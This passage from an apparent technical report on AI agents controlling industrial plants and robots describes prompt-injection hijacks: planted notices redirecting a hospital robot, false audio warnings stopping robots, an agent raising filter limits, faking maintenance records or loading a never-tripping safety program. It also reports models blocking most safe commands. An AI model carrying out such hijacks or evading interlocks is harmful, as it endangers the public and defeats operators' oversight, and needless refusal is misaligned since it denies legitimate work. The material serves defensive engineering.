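The filter depends on the outflow as much as on the level. Suppose the utility has no meter on the outlet, and an engineer has programmed the filter to assume the usual daytime demand. At night customers draw almost nothing, but the filter still allows an inflow of 0.02 m³ per second at 4 metres, where it should allow none. The level passes 4 metres after about six minutes and keeps rising slowly towards the rim at 5 metres.

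The engineer could cautiously assume that nobody is drawing water. The filter would then allow only 0.02 m³ per second at 3 metres, which just covers daytime demand, so the utility could not fill the tank above 3 metres during the day. A flow meter solves both problems, but it gives an attacker another reading to falsify.

The simplest attack is to edit the limit. If the 4 in the formula is a tag that the agent's account can write, the agent can change it to 6. The filter then limits inflow as if the tank were six metres tall. It allows the full 0.05 m³ per second up to 4.5 metres, and the real tank overflows in under twelve minutes, hardly later than with no filter. γ, the base area and any assumed outflow are vulnerable to the same attack. All these values belong where the agent's account has no write access and where a change requires an engineer at the device.

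### Filters around robots

A designer can write a formula in advance for a tank with one level and a pump, but not for every person, door and tool that a robot meets in a building. In *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) used a second language model to help write the robot's safety rules.

RoboGuard starts with general rules from a designer. The tests used three: respect privacy, don't physically harm anyone, and avoid potentially hazardous areas. A language model that isn't given the user's instructions turns the rules and the robot's current map into formal constraints, such as a ban on entering a particular region. An ordinary program then checks the robot's plan against the constraints. If the plan breaks one, the program replaces it with a plan that complies.

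The researchers attacked a robot planner based on GPT-4o with 70 prompts for seven harmful behaviours, including colliding with a person and blocking an emergency exit. They tried each prompt in three kinds of simulated environment. The strongest attack prepared without access to RoboGuard succeeded in 92.3% of attempts when the planner ran without RoboGuard and 2.3% when it ran with it. An attacker with full access to RoboGuard's internal state succeeded in 5.2%. RoboGuard still allowed all ten kinds of safe task. On a real wheeled robot, the same attack method succeeded with all 35 prompts before the researchers added RoboGuard and with none afterwards.

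The remaining failures came from the rule-writing model, which sometimes missed a constraint, for instance by not treating a hammer as a possible weapon. When the researchers stopped it from reasoning step by step, attack success in one set of tests rose from 4.3% to 12.8%, and to 25.7% when they also made its output more random. The final check is deterministic, but it enforces whatever constraints the model wrote. Ravichandran and colleagues also say that RoboGuard needs an accurate map. They tested hostile prompts from a user, not text planted in the surroundings. An attacker who could insert text into the map's labels might reach the shielded model.

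*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeGate, in which a language model lists the possible hazards of each command based on the surroundings and the person the robot is serving. Software links each hazard to a human-written template, then applies fixed rules to approve the command, reject it, or request more information. An approved command comes with a contract that states what must hold throughout the task, what must hold before particular actions, and what makes the robot stop at once.

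The researchers compared five systems on a synthetic benchmark that included 100 unsafe commands and 83 safe ones.

| System | Unsafe commands approved (of 100) | Safe commands blocked (of 83) |
|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 0 | 6 |
| GPT-4o with instructions to judge safety | 0 | 40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with the same task | 0 | 73 |
| SELP, which checks plans against constraints | 26 | 12 |
| RoboGuard | 39 | 21 |

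The results for the two plain language models show that a zero in the middle column means little by itself. Gemini approved no unsafe commands, but it also blocked seven of every eight safe ones (counting requests for clarification as blocks), which would make a robot impractical to use. SafeGate did much better, with six false refusals, but it was weaker on ambiguous commands, where the correct response was to ask a question. It asked one only 28% of the time, compared with 91% for GPT-4o.

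RoboGuard's 39 seems inconsistent with its performance in its own tests, probably because the hazards were different. Its own tests used plainly harmful behaviours that its three rules covered. In a separate simulation by Obi and colleagues, it approved 28 of 30 hazardous tasks, including every one in which the danger came from missing information or from what the robot left behind. For example, leaving an object where somebody will trip over it breaks no rule about collisions. Obi and colleagues built both the benchmark and the system that performed best.

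SafeGate's first stage is a model that reads the command, so the command's wording can affect its decision. The benchmark contained unsafe and badly specified commands, but no text written to mislead that model. SafeGate's result of zero on the benchmark is therefore weak evidence about prompt injection, though it is good evidence about careless users.

### A safe command that serves the attacker

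RoboGuard and SafeGate both check whether an action is dangerous, but an attacker may not need a dangerous action. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a hospital robot that has to carry medicine from a pharmacy desk to Nurse Station 101. Its camera captures a printed notice saying that Station 101 is closed and all packages should go to Station 103. The language model changes the plan, and the robot delivers the medicine to the wrong station while driving at a sensible speed and hitting nobody.

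Chepuri and Srivastava call an attack safety-compliant mission hijacking when the robot can carry out the plan, the safety checker accepts every step, and at least one step lies outside what the user authorised. The attacker might change the destination or the object, extend the route into a private office, or switch on a camera that the task doesn't need.

The same attack works inside the tank's safety envelope. A hijacked agent could hold the level at 1.5 metres on a day when the fire service needs a full tank, or pump only when electricity is most expensive. The barrier functions would allow both because the level stays between 1 and 4 metres.

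AuthGuard-R therefore checks authority separately. The operator's request becomes a structured mission that names the robot, the permitted actions, objects and places, numerical limits and an expiry time. The operator confirms it, and software attaches a digital signature, a code that nobody can produce without the operator's secret key. The language model can still plan the job, but a fixed program compares each proposed action with the signed mission. The robot acts only if this program and an independent safety checker both allow the action.

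At Station 101, the notice can change the model's plan but not the signed destination, so the gate rejects the trip to Station 103. The same check delays the robot if the station really has closed, because an operator has to sign a new mission first.

Chepuri and Srivastava tested eleven unauthorised actions that they had designed to be physically safe. A safety checker alone necessarily accepted all eleven, so the result shows that such a checker can accept unauthorised actions, but not how often this happens. Adding AuthGuard-R blocked all eleven and still let through seven legitimate actions.

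Two language models then received missions together with planted text, such as words read by a camera or a transcript of speech. The text was meant to change the mission in six ways. Some trials used fixed templates, and in others a second copy of the model rewrote the text based on the planner's response.

| Planner | Planted text | Trials that produced a hijacked action | Rejected by AuthGuard-R |
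|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Fixed | 11 of 60 | 11 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Rewritten | 12 of 60 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Fixed | 50 of 60 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Rewritten | 36 of 60 | 36 |

Of the 240 trials, 109 produced a hijacked action, and AuthGuard-R rejected all 109. The models differed greatly in how often they followed the planted text, but AuthGuard-R's decisions didn't depend on which model proposed the action, so a plant that switched to a cheaper model would keep this protection.

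A perfect score is less surprising for a fixed program than for a model, because the gate only compares fields. It can fail if the mission is wrong, as it did in an early run. The researchers meant to let the robot return to base only when its battery was low, but they left that condition out of the mission, so the gate accepted an unwanted return. It rejected the same action once they added the condition. More trials of the same six attacks would reveal little about such omissions, so a harder test would use missions written by busy nurses or plant operators.

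The results are also preliminary because the experiment only compared proposed actions with missions on a computer, without a real or simulated robot. Seven legitimate actions are also too few to show how often the gate would obstruct ordinary work.

For the utility, a signed mission might let the agent set Tank 1's level between 2.5 and 4 metres, at most four times, between 22:00 and 06:00 tonight. Unlike a standing permission, it expires with the job. The gate would refuse a setpoint of 1.5 metres, or any change at noon, even though both are physically safe. But a planted note can still influence any choice the mission leaves open. An operator could prevent this by signing the exact schedule, but then she would be doing much of the work the utility bought the optimiser to do.

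### Stopping a machine with false warnings

An attacker can also exploit a system's caution. In *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) added short warnings to the audio transcript of a simulated household robot, as if someone had hidden a cheap loudspeaker in the room. The warnings were phrases that a robot ought to take seriously, such as "emergency stop" and "thermal runaway detected in motor", and contained no harmful instructions.

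The table shows how often the robot stopped when the researchers used their most effective phrases.

| Warnings in the transcript | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5 Nano | InternVL3.5 | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One phrase | 74.2% | 64.6% | 38.3% | 70.0% |
| The same phrase three times | 80.0% | 59.4% | 29.2% | 43.3% |
| Three different phrases | 98.3% | 95.6% | 79.2% | 90.0% |

Repeating a phrase usually made it less effective, while different phrases reinforced one another. Steinberg and Gal suggest that the models treat different warnings as independent evidence of one emergency. That would be reasonable if the warnings came from separate sensors, but they all came from the attacker.

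The researchers tried six sets of defensive instructions. Telling the models to treat all audio as unreliable cut the average rate of stops from 67.6% to 11.7%. It also made them deaf to real danger, since all four responded to fewer than 7% of genuine hazards. Qwen3-VL stopped in only 10% of attacks under this instruction, but in another 88% it acknowledged the warning instead of getting on with its task. (It often did this without an attack too. By the researchers' baseline, the attack accounted for about 31 percentage points of the disruption.)

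A typical safety envelope doesn't prevent unwanted stops, because it nearly always permits stopping. AuthGuard-R doesn't prevent them either. Chepuri and Srivastava list false warnings among their attack categories, but a gate that rejects unauthorised actions can't make a stationary robot carry on. The tank's lower barrier function is an exception because, when the water is getting low, it can override a command to stop the pump.

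Attackers can also exploit the envelope itself. If they make the level sensor read 5 metres when the actual level is 3, the filter blocks all inflow, and customers gradually empty the tank. Under Simplex, a few bad commands can keep the agent out of service for days.

A better defence is to stop using words as evidence about equipment. Motor temperature should come from a sensor in the motor, and a person who wants to stop a robot should have a button. In the experiment, a warning was less likely to stop the robot if a camera could check it. Across all models and defences, the warning about a spill on the floor stopped the robot in 2.4% of trials, compared with 10.9% for the warning about an overheating motor. Steinberg and Gal recommend that something other than the language model decide whether a warning is genuine, for example by verifying the speaker's voice before the transcript reaches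 the model, but they did not test such designs.

### Who writes the envelope

The utility's process engineer is the natural person to write the safety envelope, because its limits depend on details such as the tank being five metres high, the pump taking 20 seconds to stop and customers drawing almost nothing at night. The company that makes the agent knows none of this, and the maker of the SCADA software knows only what a customer has configured. The engineer works from equipment specifications and a hazard analysis, a structured review of what could go wrong at each point in the process. Operators should contribute too, because they know which odd-looking commands are routine, and people soon widen or switch off a limit that blocks a routine command.

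A language model could draft the rules, as one does in RoboGuard. For a plant, the engineer can have the model draft them once, in advance, and check the draft before loading it. This is safer than generating new constraints while the plant is running, but it carries the same risk as using coding assistants, because a sentence planted in a specification could make the model raise a limit in the draft.

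Even a careful author of constraints covers only the hazards she thinks of. Obi and colleagues write that checking against constraints is "structurally blind to everything else". The filter on the tank's level, for example, lets a valve close in one second, because the resulting pressure surge bursts a pipe without raising the level. SafeGate tries to close such gaps by refusing a command when its model detects a hazard that has no template and asking the user to write one, but this helps only if the model detects the hazard.

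Separate envelopes can also fail because, as Ma and colleagues argue, actions that are safe individually can add up to an unsafe result. Suppose the utility fills two tanks from one water main, and the safety filter for each tank allows up to 0.04 m³ per second. If the main can supply only 0.06 m³ per second before its pressure drops, a hijacked agent can stay within both envelopes while drawing 0.08, leaving the houses along the main without enough pressure. The engineer can add a limit on the total flow, but only after recognising that the tanks compete for water.

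She can leave fewer gaps by listing what is allowed instead of what is forbidden. An envelope that permits only combinations of level, flow and valve speed that the plant has used safely before would have blocked the one-second closure, even if nobody had thought of pressure surges. It would also block sensible responses to a drought or a broken pump, so an operator would need a way to override it that the agent can't use.

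A safety envelope works better for a tank than for a robot that is supposed to do any household chore. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) argues that such a robot may need guardrails with safety knowledge as broad as its range of tasks, and warns that a robot which hands too many decisions to people can overwhelm them. Such a guardrail would probably have to include a learned model, and if that model reads text from the robot's surroundings, an attacker can plant instructions in that text. The utility can avoid this risk because an engineer can describe its tank with a few numbers.

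## Physical interlocks and independent safety systems

A software envelope fails if its level reading is wrong or if the agent can edit its limits, so the water utility also needs protection that works when the agent, the SCADA server and the PLC have all gone wrong. Engineers arrange this protection in layers, each of which acts if the earlier ones fail.

### From the alarm to the overflow pipe

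The alarm at 4 metres comes first. It depends on the operator, and a hijacked agent may be able to silence it.

If she doesn't act, a safety instrumented system (SIS) can. An SIS is a separate set of sensors, logic and actuators used only to bring a process to a safe state. At the tank, it would measure the level with its own sensor and cut off the pump at 4.5 metres. The logic usually runs in a safety controller, a type of PLC built to fail predictably, often with duplicate processors and constant checks for faults. But an attacker who reaches the computer that engineers use to program the safety controller may be able to change its program.

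An interlock is a device or fixed logic that blocks or stops an action when a specified physical condition holds, regardless of any command. A hardwired interlock uses only switches and wires. The utility's PLC starts the pump through a contactor, a heavy-duty switch that closes when current flows through its coil. An electrician can route that current through a float switch in the tank. When the water reaches 4.5 metres, the float tips and cuts the current, and a spring opens the contactor. The pump loses power even if the PLC's output is still on and the SCADA screen shows three metres. The circuit also fails safe, because a broken wire stops the pump.

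Mechanical protection doesn't need electricity. On a pressure vessel, a spring holds a relief valve shut until the pressure is high enough to push it open. On a water tank, an overflow pipe just below the rim can carry excess water to a drain. The pipe has to carry at least the 0.05 m³ per second that the pump can deliver, so a utility that later installs a bigger pump may also need a bigger pipe.

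| Layer | At the tank | Can someone change it over a network? |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm and operator | Alarm at 4 metres | Yes, by changing the threshold or the displayed level |
| SIS | Own sensor and safety controller, trip at 4.5 metres | Sometimes, through the computer that programs it |
| Hardwired interlock | Float switch at 4.5 metres | No |
| Mechanical protection | Overflow pipe below the rim | No |

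A tank this simple would probably not have both an SIS and a float switch. The utility could use either one for the 4.5-metre trip, or add a few lines to the PLC's program. All three would stop an ordinary overfill, but they differ greatly in how well they withstand an attack.

### How often a layer fails

The probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the chance that a protective layer does not work when it is needed. A float switch's PFD depends on how often someone tests the switch, because water rarely reaches the float and it can seize without anyone noticing.

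Suppose the switch seizes once in 50 years on average, and a technician tests it every year. On average it seizes halfway between two tests, so it stays out of action for half a year. Its PFD is the fraction of time it spends out of action:

1/50 × 1/2 = 0.01

If the technician tests the float switch every five years instead of every year, its probability of failure on demand (PFD) rises to about 0.05. Planted text could cause an agent that manages work orders to mark the annual test as done, and nobody would visit the tank. The switch would then become less reliable even though it has no network connection. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* found that maintenance paperwork was among the easiest targets for false output. The utility can prevent a false entry by having the technician sign a test record that the agent can't edit.

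IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industries, sorts safety functions into safety integrity levels (SILs) by their PFD.

| Safety integrity level | PFD |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 |

The level applies to the whole function, from sensor to pump, so an expensive safety controller doesn't make up for an unreliable sensor. It also determines how rigorously engineers must design and check the system, because they can't assign a meaningful failure rate to a programming mistake as they can to a switch that wears out.

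### Calculating the frequency of accidents

Layers of protection analysis (LOPA) is a common way to decide whether a plant has enough protection. The analyst estimates how often something starts a dangerous sequence, then multiplies by the PFD of each layer:

accident frequency = frequency of the starting event × PFD₁ × PFD₂ × …

Suppose a faulty valve or a typing error starts to overfill the tank once in ten years. The alarm and operator fail one time in ten, and the trip fails one time in a hundred. The tank then overflows 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 times a year, or once in 10,000 years.

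Suppose one prompt injection a year hijacks the agent, which silences the alarm before overfilling the tank. The alarm layer then always fails, so its PFD is 1. If the agent can also disable the trip, the trip's PFD is also 1, and no protection remains in the calculation.

| Starting event | Frequency per year | PFD of alarm and operator | PFD of trip | Tank overflows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fault | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | Once in 10,000 years |
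| Hijacked agent silences the alarm | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | Once in 100 years |
| Hijacked agent also disables the trip | 1 | 1 | 1 | Once a year |

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has data on enough incidents to estimate how often hijacks succeed. But the calculation shows how rare hijacks would have to be for the utility to ignore them. With a working trip and a silenced alarm, one hijack in 100 years would cause as many overflows as all the ordinary faults together. If the agent can disable the trip, one hijack in 10,000 years would cause as many.

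LOPA assumes that layers fail randomly and independently, which may not be true even without an attacker. If the alarm and the trip share a level sensor that is unavailable 0.5% of the time, both fail whenever it does. With the same overall PFDs of 0.1 and 0.01, ordinary faults would then cause an overflow about once in 1,800 years instead of once in 10,000. An attacker can make the estimate much less accurate still by deliberately defeating several layers when the plant needs them.

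A more cautious analyst would assume that the hijack succeeds, set the PFD of every layer the agent can reach to 1, and see what protection remains. If the trip is a float switch, it still has a PFD of 0.01. Adding an overflow pipe with the same PFD would bring the frequency of flooding back to once in 10,000 years, even with one hijack a year. In their guidance on AI in OT, CISA and its partners recommend adding an AI system's failure states to the plant's existing safety procedures. For the utility, this would mean repeating the calculation before connecting the agent.

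Repeated attempts also help an attacker much less against a float switch than against a language model, because a switch that works on Monday will almost certainly work on Tuesday. Suppose a hijacked agent tries to overfill the tank every day. After the switch seizes, the next attempt causes an overflow, which reveals the fault. If a technician then repairs the switch promptly, and daily trips don't wear out the switch or the contactor, the tank overflows about once in 50 years, which is how often the switch seizes. Multiplying 365 attempts by 0.01 would wrongly predict more than three overflows a year.

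### Therac-25

The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave patients massive overdoses in six known cases between June 1985 and January 1987, causing deaths and serious injuries (Leveson and Turner, 1993, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*). These were accidents rather than attacks. The machine's software had errors, and AECL relied on it almost entirely for safety.

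An earlier model, the Therac-20, had one of the same errors as the Therac-25. *The Therac-25 Incidents* reports that this error was implicated in the deaths at a hospital in Tyler, Texas, but that hardware interlocks limited its consequences on the Therac-20. The comparison is informative because the two machines shared a fault but had different protection.

The operators had little chance of noticing an overdose because the intense beam saturated the ion chambers that measured the radiation, and they indicated a low dose. Leveson and Turner point out that it is no use asking operators to check software unless they have some way to detect its errors. An operator whose screen shows a falsified tank level has the same problem.

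AECL's calculations gave false reassurance. Its first safety analysis did not include software. After an accident in Hamilton, Ontario, the company blamed a faulty microswitch, though its engineers could not reproduce the fault. It claimed that its repair had made the machine safer by five orders of magnitude, which Leveson and Turner found hard to justify. They warn that such analyses leave out factors that are hard to quantify, even when those factors matter more than everything included. A LOPA for the utility would have a similar flaw if it covered worn switches and typing errors but not a hijacked agent.

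In February 1987, after another overdose and a second software defect, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) declared the machine defective. FDA staff explained in an internal memorandum that the agency could not find every way the software might fail. The FDA asked for a hardware interlock on the turntable, a rotating part that had to be in the correct position before the beam came on. AECL also added a circuit that shut off the beam after a single pulse if it detected an unsafe level of radiation, which protected patients from software errors that nobody had found yet.

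Leveson and Turner conclude that engineers should not remove standard hardware interlocks when they add computer control. At the utility, someone may propose removing the float switch because the PLC already has a trip at 4.5 metres. Removing it would save an annual test and probably cause no trouble for years.

An interlock can also lose its independence while staying in place. *The Therac-25*, Leveson's retrospective on the accidents, observes that software often controls the hardware backups engineers still use. The utility could make this mistake by wiring its float switch to an input on the PLC instead of through the contactor's coil. The switch would look the same from the top of the tank, but it would work only if the PLC's program responded to it.

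### Triton

In 2017, attackers installed malware known as Triton, Trisis or HatMan in the safety system of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), the US government attributes the malware to a Russian state research institute.

The attackers moved from the plant's IT network through its OT network to the safety system, whose Schneider Electric Triconex controllers were designed to shut the plant down in an emergency. The Triton malware altered the software running in the controllers' memory and gave the attackers complete remote control of the safety system.

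ICS-CERT's *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2017), a US government analysis of the Triton malware, explains that a degraded SIS leads to harm only if something goes wrong with the process at the same time. In LOPA terms, the attackers had raised one layer's PFD to 1, but harm still required an initiating event, caused by them or by an ordinary fault. The attack never reached that stage because bugs in Triton led several safety controllers to detect an anomaly, and the plant automatically entered a safe state. Investigators looking into the shutdown then found the malware.

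The controllers had a physical key switch that prevented anyone from loading a program when it was set to "RUN" or "REMOTE". When it was set to "PROGRAM", anyone on the safety network with the right software could try. The controllers' programming protocol didn't require a password or other authentication. Restricting network addresses would not have stopped an attacker who had taken over the authorised programming computer. Once Triton was in place, the attackers could send it commands whatever the position of the key, so turning the key back would not have shut them out.

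ICS-CERT notes that a plant can rarely leave the key at "RUN" permanently, because engineers sometimes need to reprogram the safety system. Kfir, chief technology officer of the security company Radiflow, claims that operators often leave the key at "PROGRAM" for convenience, so that engineers can make changes without walking to the controller. Kfir gives no figures, and Radiflow sells protection for such systems.

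Triton's makers evidently put a lot of work into it, designing it for one model of controller and a narrow range of software versions. It did not involve prompt injection or an AI agent, but an agent with access to an engineer's programming tools could do some of the same damage without any malware, for example by loading a safety program that never trips.

### Conditions for independence

Therac-25 had no adequate independent safety system, and the plant that Triton attacked had one that intruders could reach. The tank's trip therefore has to meet several conditions before the utility can count it as a separate layer of protection against a hijacked agent.

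| Condition | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Its own sensor | One false reading of 3 metres disables the alarm and the trip together |
| Its own logic | A change to the PLC's program removes the trip |
| Its own means of stopping the pump | A contactor whose contacts have welded together keeps the pump running |
| Its own network, or none | An intruder on the SCADA network can send commands to the safety controller |
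| Separate engineering access | A hijacked agent on the engineer's laptop can load a new safety program |
| A physical key switch | The safety controller accepts a new program at any time |
| No agent with write access | Planted text can change the trip through a permitted connection |

A float switch that opens its own contactor meets all these conditions. It meets the last four almost automatically because it has no program and no network. The need for a separate contactor is easy to overlook. If the PLC and the float switch share one, a hijacked agent could start and stop the pump repeatedly until the contacts overheat and weld together, then let the tank fill. The float switch would cut the current to the coil, but the welded contacts would keep the pump running.

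For a programmable safety instrumented system, the FBI recommends an isolated network, controllers in locked cabinets, and programming computers that connect only to the safety network. It also advises plants to audit the physical keys and show operators an alarm whenever a key is in the PROGRAM position. That alarm should come from a circuit the agent can't change.

A plant can take these precautions and still let its agent read data from the safety system. The FBI suggests a one-way gateway for applications that need data from an SIS. The utility's agent could use this data to explain why the pump tripped, but it couldn't reset the trip or raise the trip limit.

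Isolation alone doesn't remove the risk from a coding assistant. If a planted instruction makes the assistant raise the trip level from 4.5 to 5.5 metres in a draft safety program, the key switch won't block the change, because the engineer turns it himself to load the program. A second engineer should compare the program with the written safety requirements, and someone should then fill the tank to 4.5 metres and confirm that the pump stops. Loading a draft that nobody has checked comes close to letting an LLM make safety decisions, which CISA and its partners advise against.

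### Costs and limits of interlocks

A needless trip costs money and can be hazardous. After the float switch stops the pump at 4.5 metres, the tank holds 45 m³ of water, which customers use in under 38 minutes during the day. If a technician has to drive for an hour to reset the trip, the taps run dry. An attacker could cause this by filling the tank to 4.5 metres.

The utility could instead let the pump restart automatically when the level falls to 4 metres. If the agent's command were still in force, the pump would start and stop about every seven minutes. This would wear the equipment, but it would neither flood the site nor cut off the supply, and the operator would have time to disconnect the agent. Automatic restarting suits a water tank, but it would be dangerous on a machine that had stopped because someone's hand was inside it. In a plant where every shutdown is expensive, engineers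 can install three sensors and require two of them to agree before a trip, so that one faulty sensor can't cause a shutdown or prevent one.

Needless trips can also be evidence of an intrusion. The shutdown in the Triton attack interrupted production, but it also led the plant to discover the intruders.

Bypasses during maintenance are a more serious weakness. A technician may have to bypass the float switch to repair it. If the utility leaves the bypass in place for four days a year, the switch is out of action 1.1% of the time for that reason alone, which roughly doubles its PFD. Against an attacker the figure could be far worse, because an agent that reads work orders can find out when the switch is bypassed and act then, while the PFD is 1.

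A bypass should therefore need a physical key, trigger an alarm and expire after a few hours. The utility can also remove the agent's write access before anyone inserts the key. This causes little disruption, because the PLC can run the tank without the agent for an afternoon.

Some harms have no simple physical limit. A float switch works because too much water always means a high level. It can't prevent the pressure surge from a valve that closes too fast, but the utility can fit gearing that makes the valve unable to close in less than a minute. Disinfectant is harder to control this way. A small dosing pump or supply tank limits how much anyone can add, but too little disinfectant is also dangerous, and no device of this kind makes the pump run. The utility needs an instrument that tests the water and a procedure for acting on the result.

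This problem is more common with robots. Ma and colleagues point out that small differences in a robot's position, its contact with an object or the object's material can make a safe action hazardous. A grip suitable for a metal part could crush a hand. Limiting the motor's force protects the hand but may leave the robot unable to lift the part. Physical limits also don't prevent a delivery to the wrong nurse station, so they complement a check that the command was authorized but don't replace it.

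Many older plants lack good interlocks. Adding a float switch to one tank is a small job, but a large plant may have hundreds of hazards, decades of undocumented wiring and few planned shutdowns for installation work. Operators can still withhold write access from the agent until they have protected the equipment it would control. They could start by granting access to a single pump that already has a float switch.

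### IEC 61511 and the EU Machinery Regulation

IEC 61511 requires a company to analyse the hazards of its process, decide how much risk each safety function has to remove, and design, test and maintain the function accordingly. Since its 2016 edition, it has also required the company to assess security risks to the safety instrumented system (SIS) and design the SIS to withstand the risks identified. Unless the ordinary control system meets the same standard, the company has to keep it separate enough from the SIS that a control system failure can't compromise the SIS. While part of the SIS is bypassed, the process may continue only if other measures reduce the risk enough.

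The standard also does not let a company claim a PFD better than 0.1 for its ordinary control system as a protective layer. If the utility built its trip only in the PLC, the earlier calculation would therefore give an overflow from ordinary faults once in 1,000 years instead of once in 10,000. Even that estimate would be too optimistic if the PLC also generated the alarm. IEC 61511 does not require a hardwired interlock, and it is not itself a law, though regulators may treat it as good practice.

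The European Union's Machinery Regulation is binding, but it mainly concerns manufacturers. It applies from 20 January 2027, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) confirms. (A report by the Cyprus News Agency on 5 October 2026 gave 14 January, the date in the regulation before a correction.)

Several of its requirements are relevant to a hijacked agent. Connecting a machine to another device, including a remote device, must not lead to a hazardous situation. Where the risks justify it, control systems must withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties". The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules if that could create a hazard. The machine must not start unexpectedly, its stop control must take priority over its start controls, and releasing an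 emergency stop must not restart it. The machine must also collect evidence of changes to its software, whether legitimate or not.

These requirements apply whether or not the attacker used a language model. A manufacturer that sells a pump with a remote interface will have to consider what happens when someone sends it a harmful command, and planted text is now a foreseeable way to send one. The regulation lets the manufacturer choose the protection, so a well-protected program may be enough even where a float switch would be simpler.

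Gowling WLG's *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026) explains that machine learning with self-evolving behaviour needs certification by an independent body if it performs a safety function in machinery. A model that doesn't change after installation may fall outside this requirement, and an agent that only sends setpoints probably doesn't perform a safety function.

The rules for AI in machinery are also incomplete. In July 2026 the European Union moved machinery out of the part of the AI Act whose requirements for high-risk systems apply directly. The European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation so that they apply by 2 August 2028. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* calls the interval a "two-year limbo" and gives the example of a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a pedestrian and doesn't brake. EUROGIP replies,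 in effect, that the regulation's essential safety requirements still apply in full. That is a good answer for a pump exposed to malicious commands, which those requirements already cover, but a weaker one for the forklift, because the missing rules concern matters such as the quality of the training data.

Existing equipment is a larger gap. According to Baker McKenzie (2025), machinery that reaches the EU market before 20 January 2027 has to comply with the older 2006 directive. A utility that connects an agent in 2028 to a pump that reached the market before that date may take on a manufacturer's duties if the change counts as a substantial modification, which depends on whether it creates a new hazard that calls for new protection. Because plants keep OT equipment for so long, many machines that agents control in the 2030s will predate the rule on malicious attempts.
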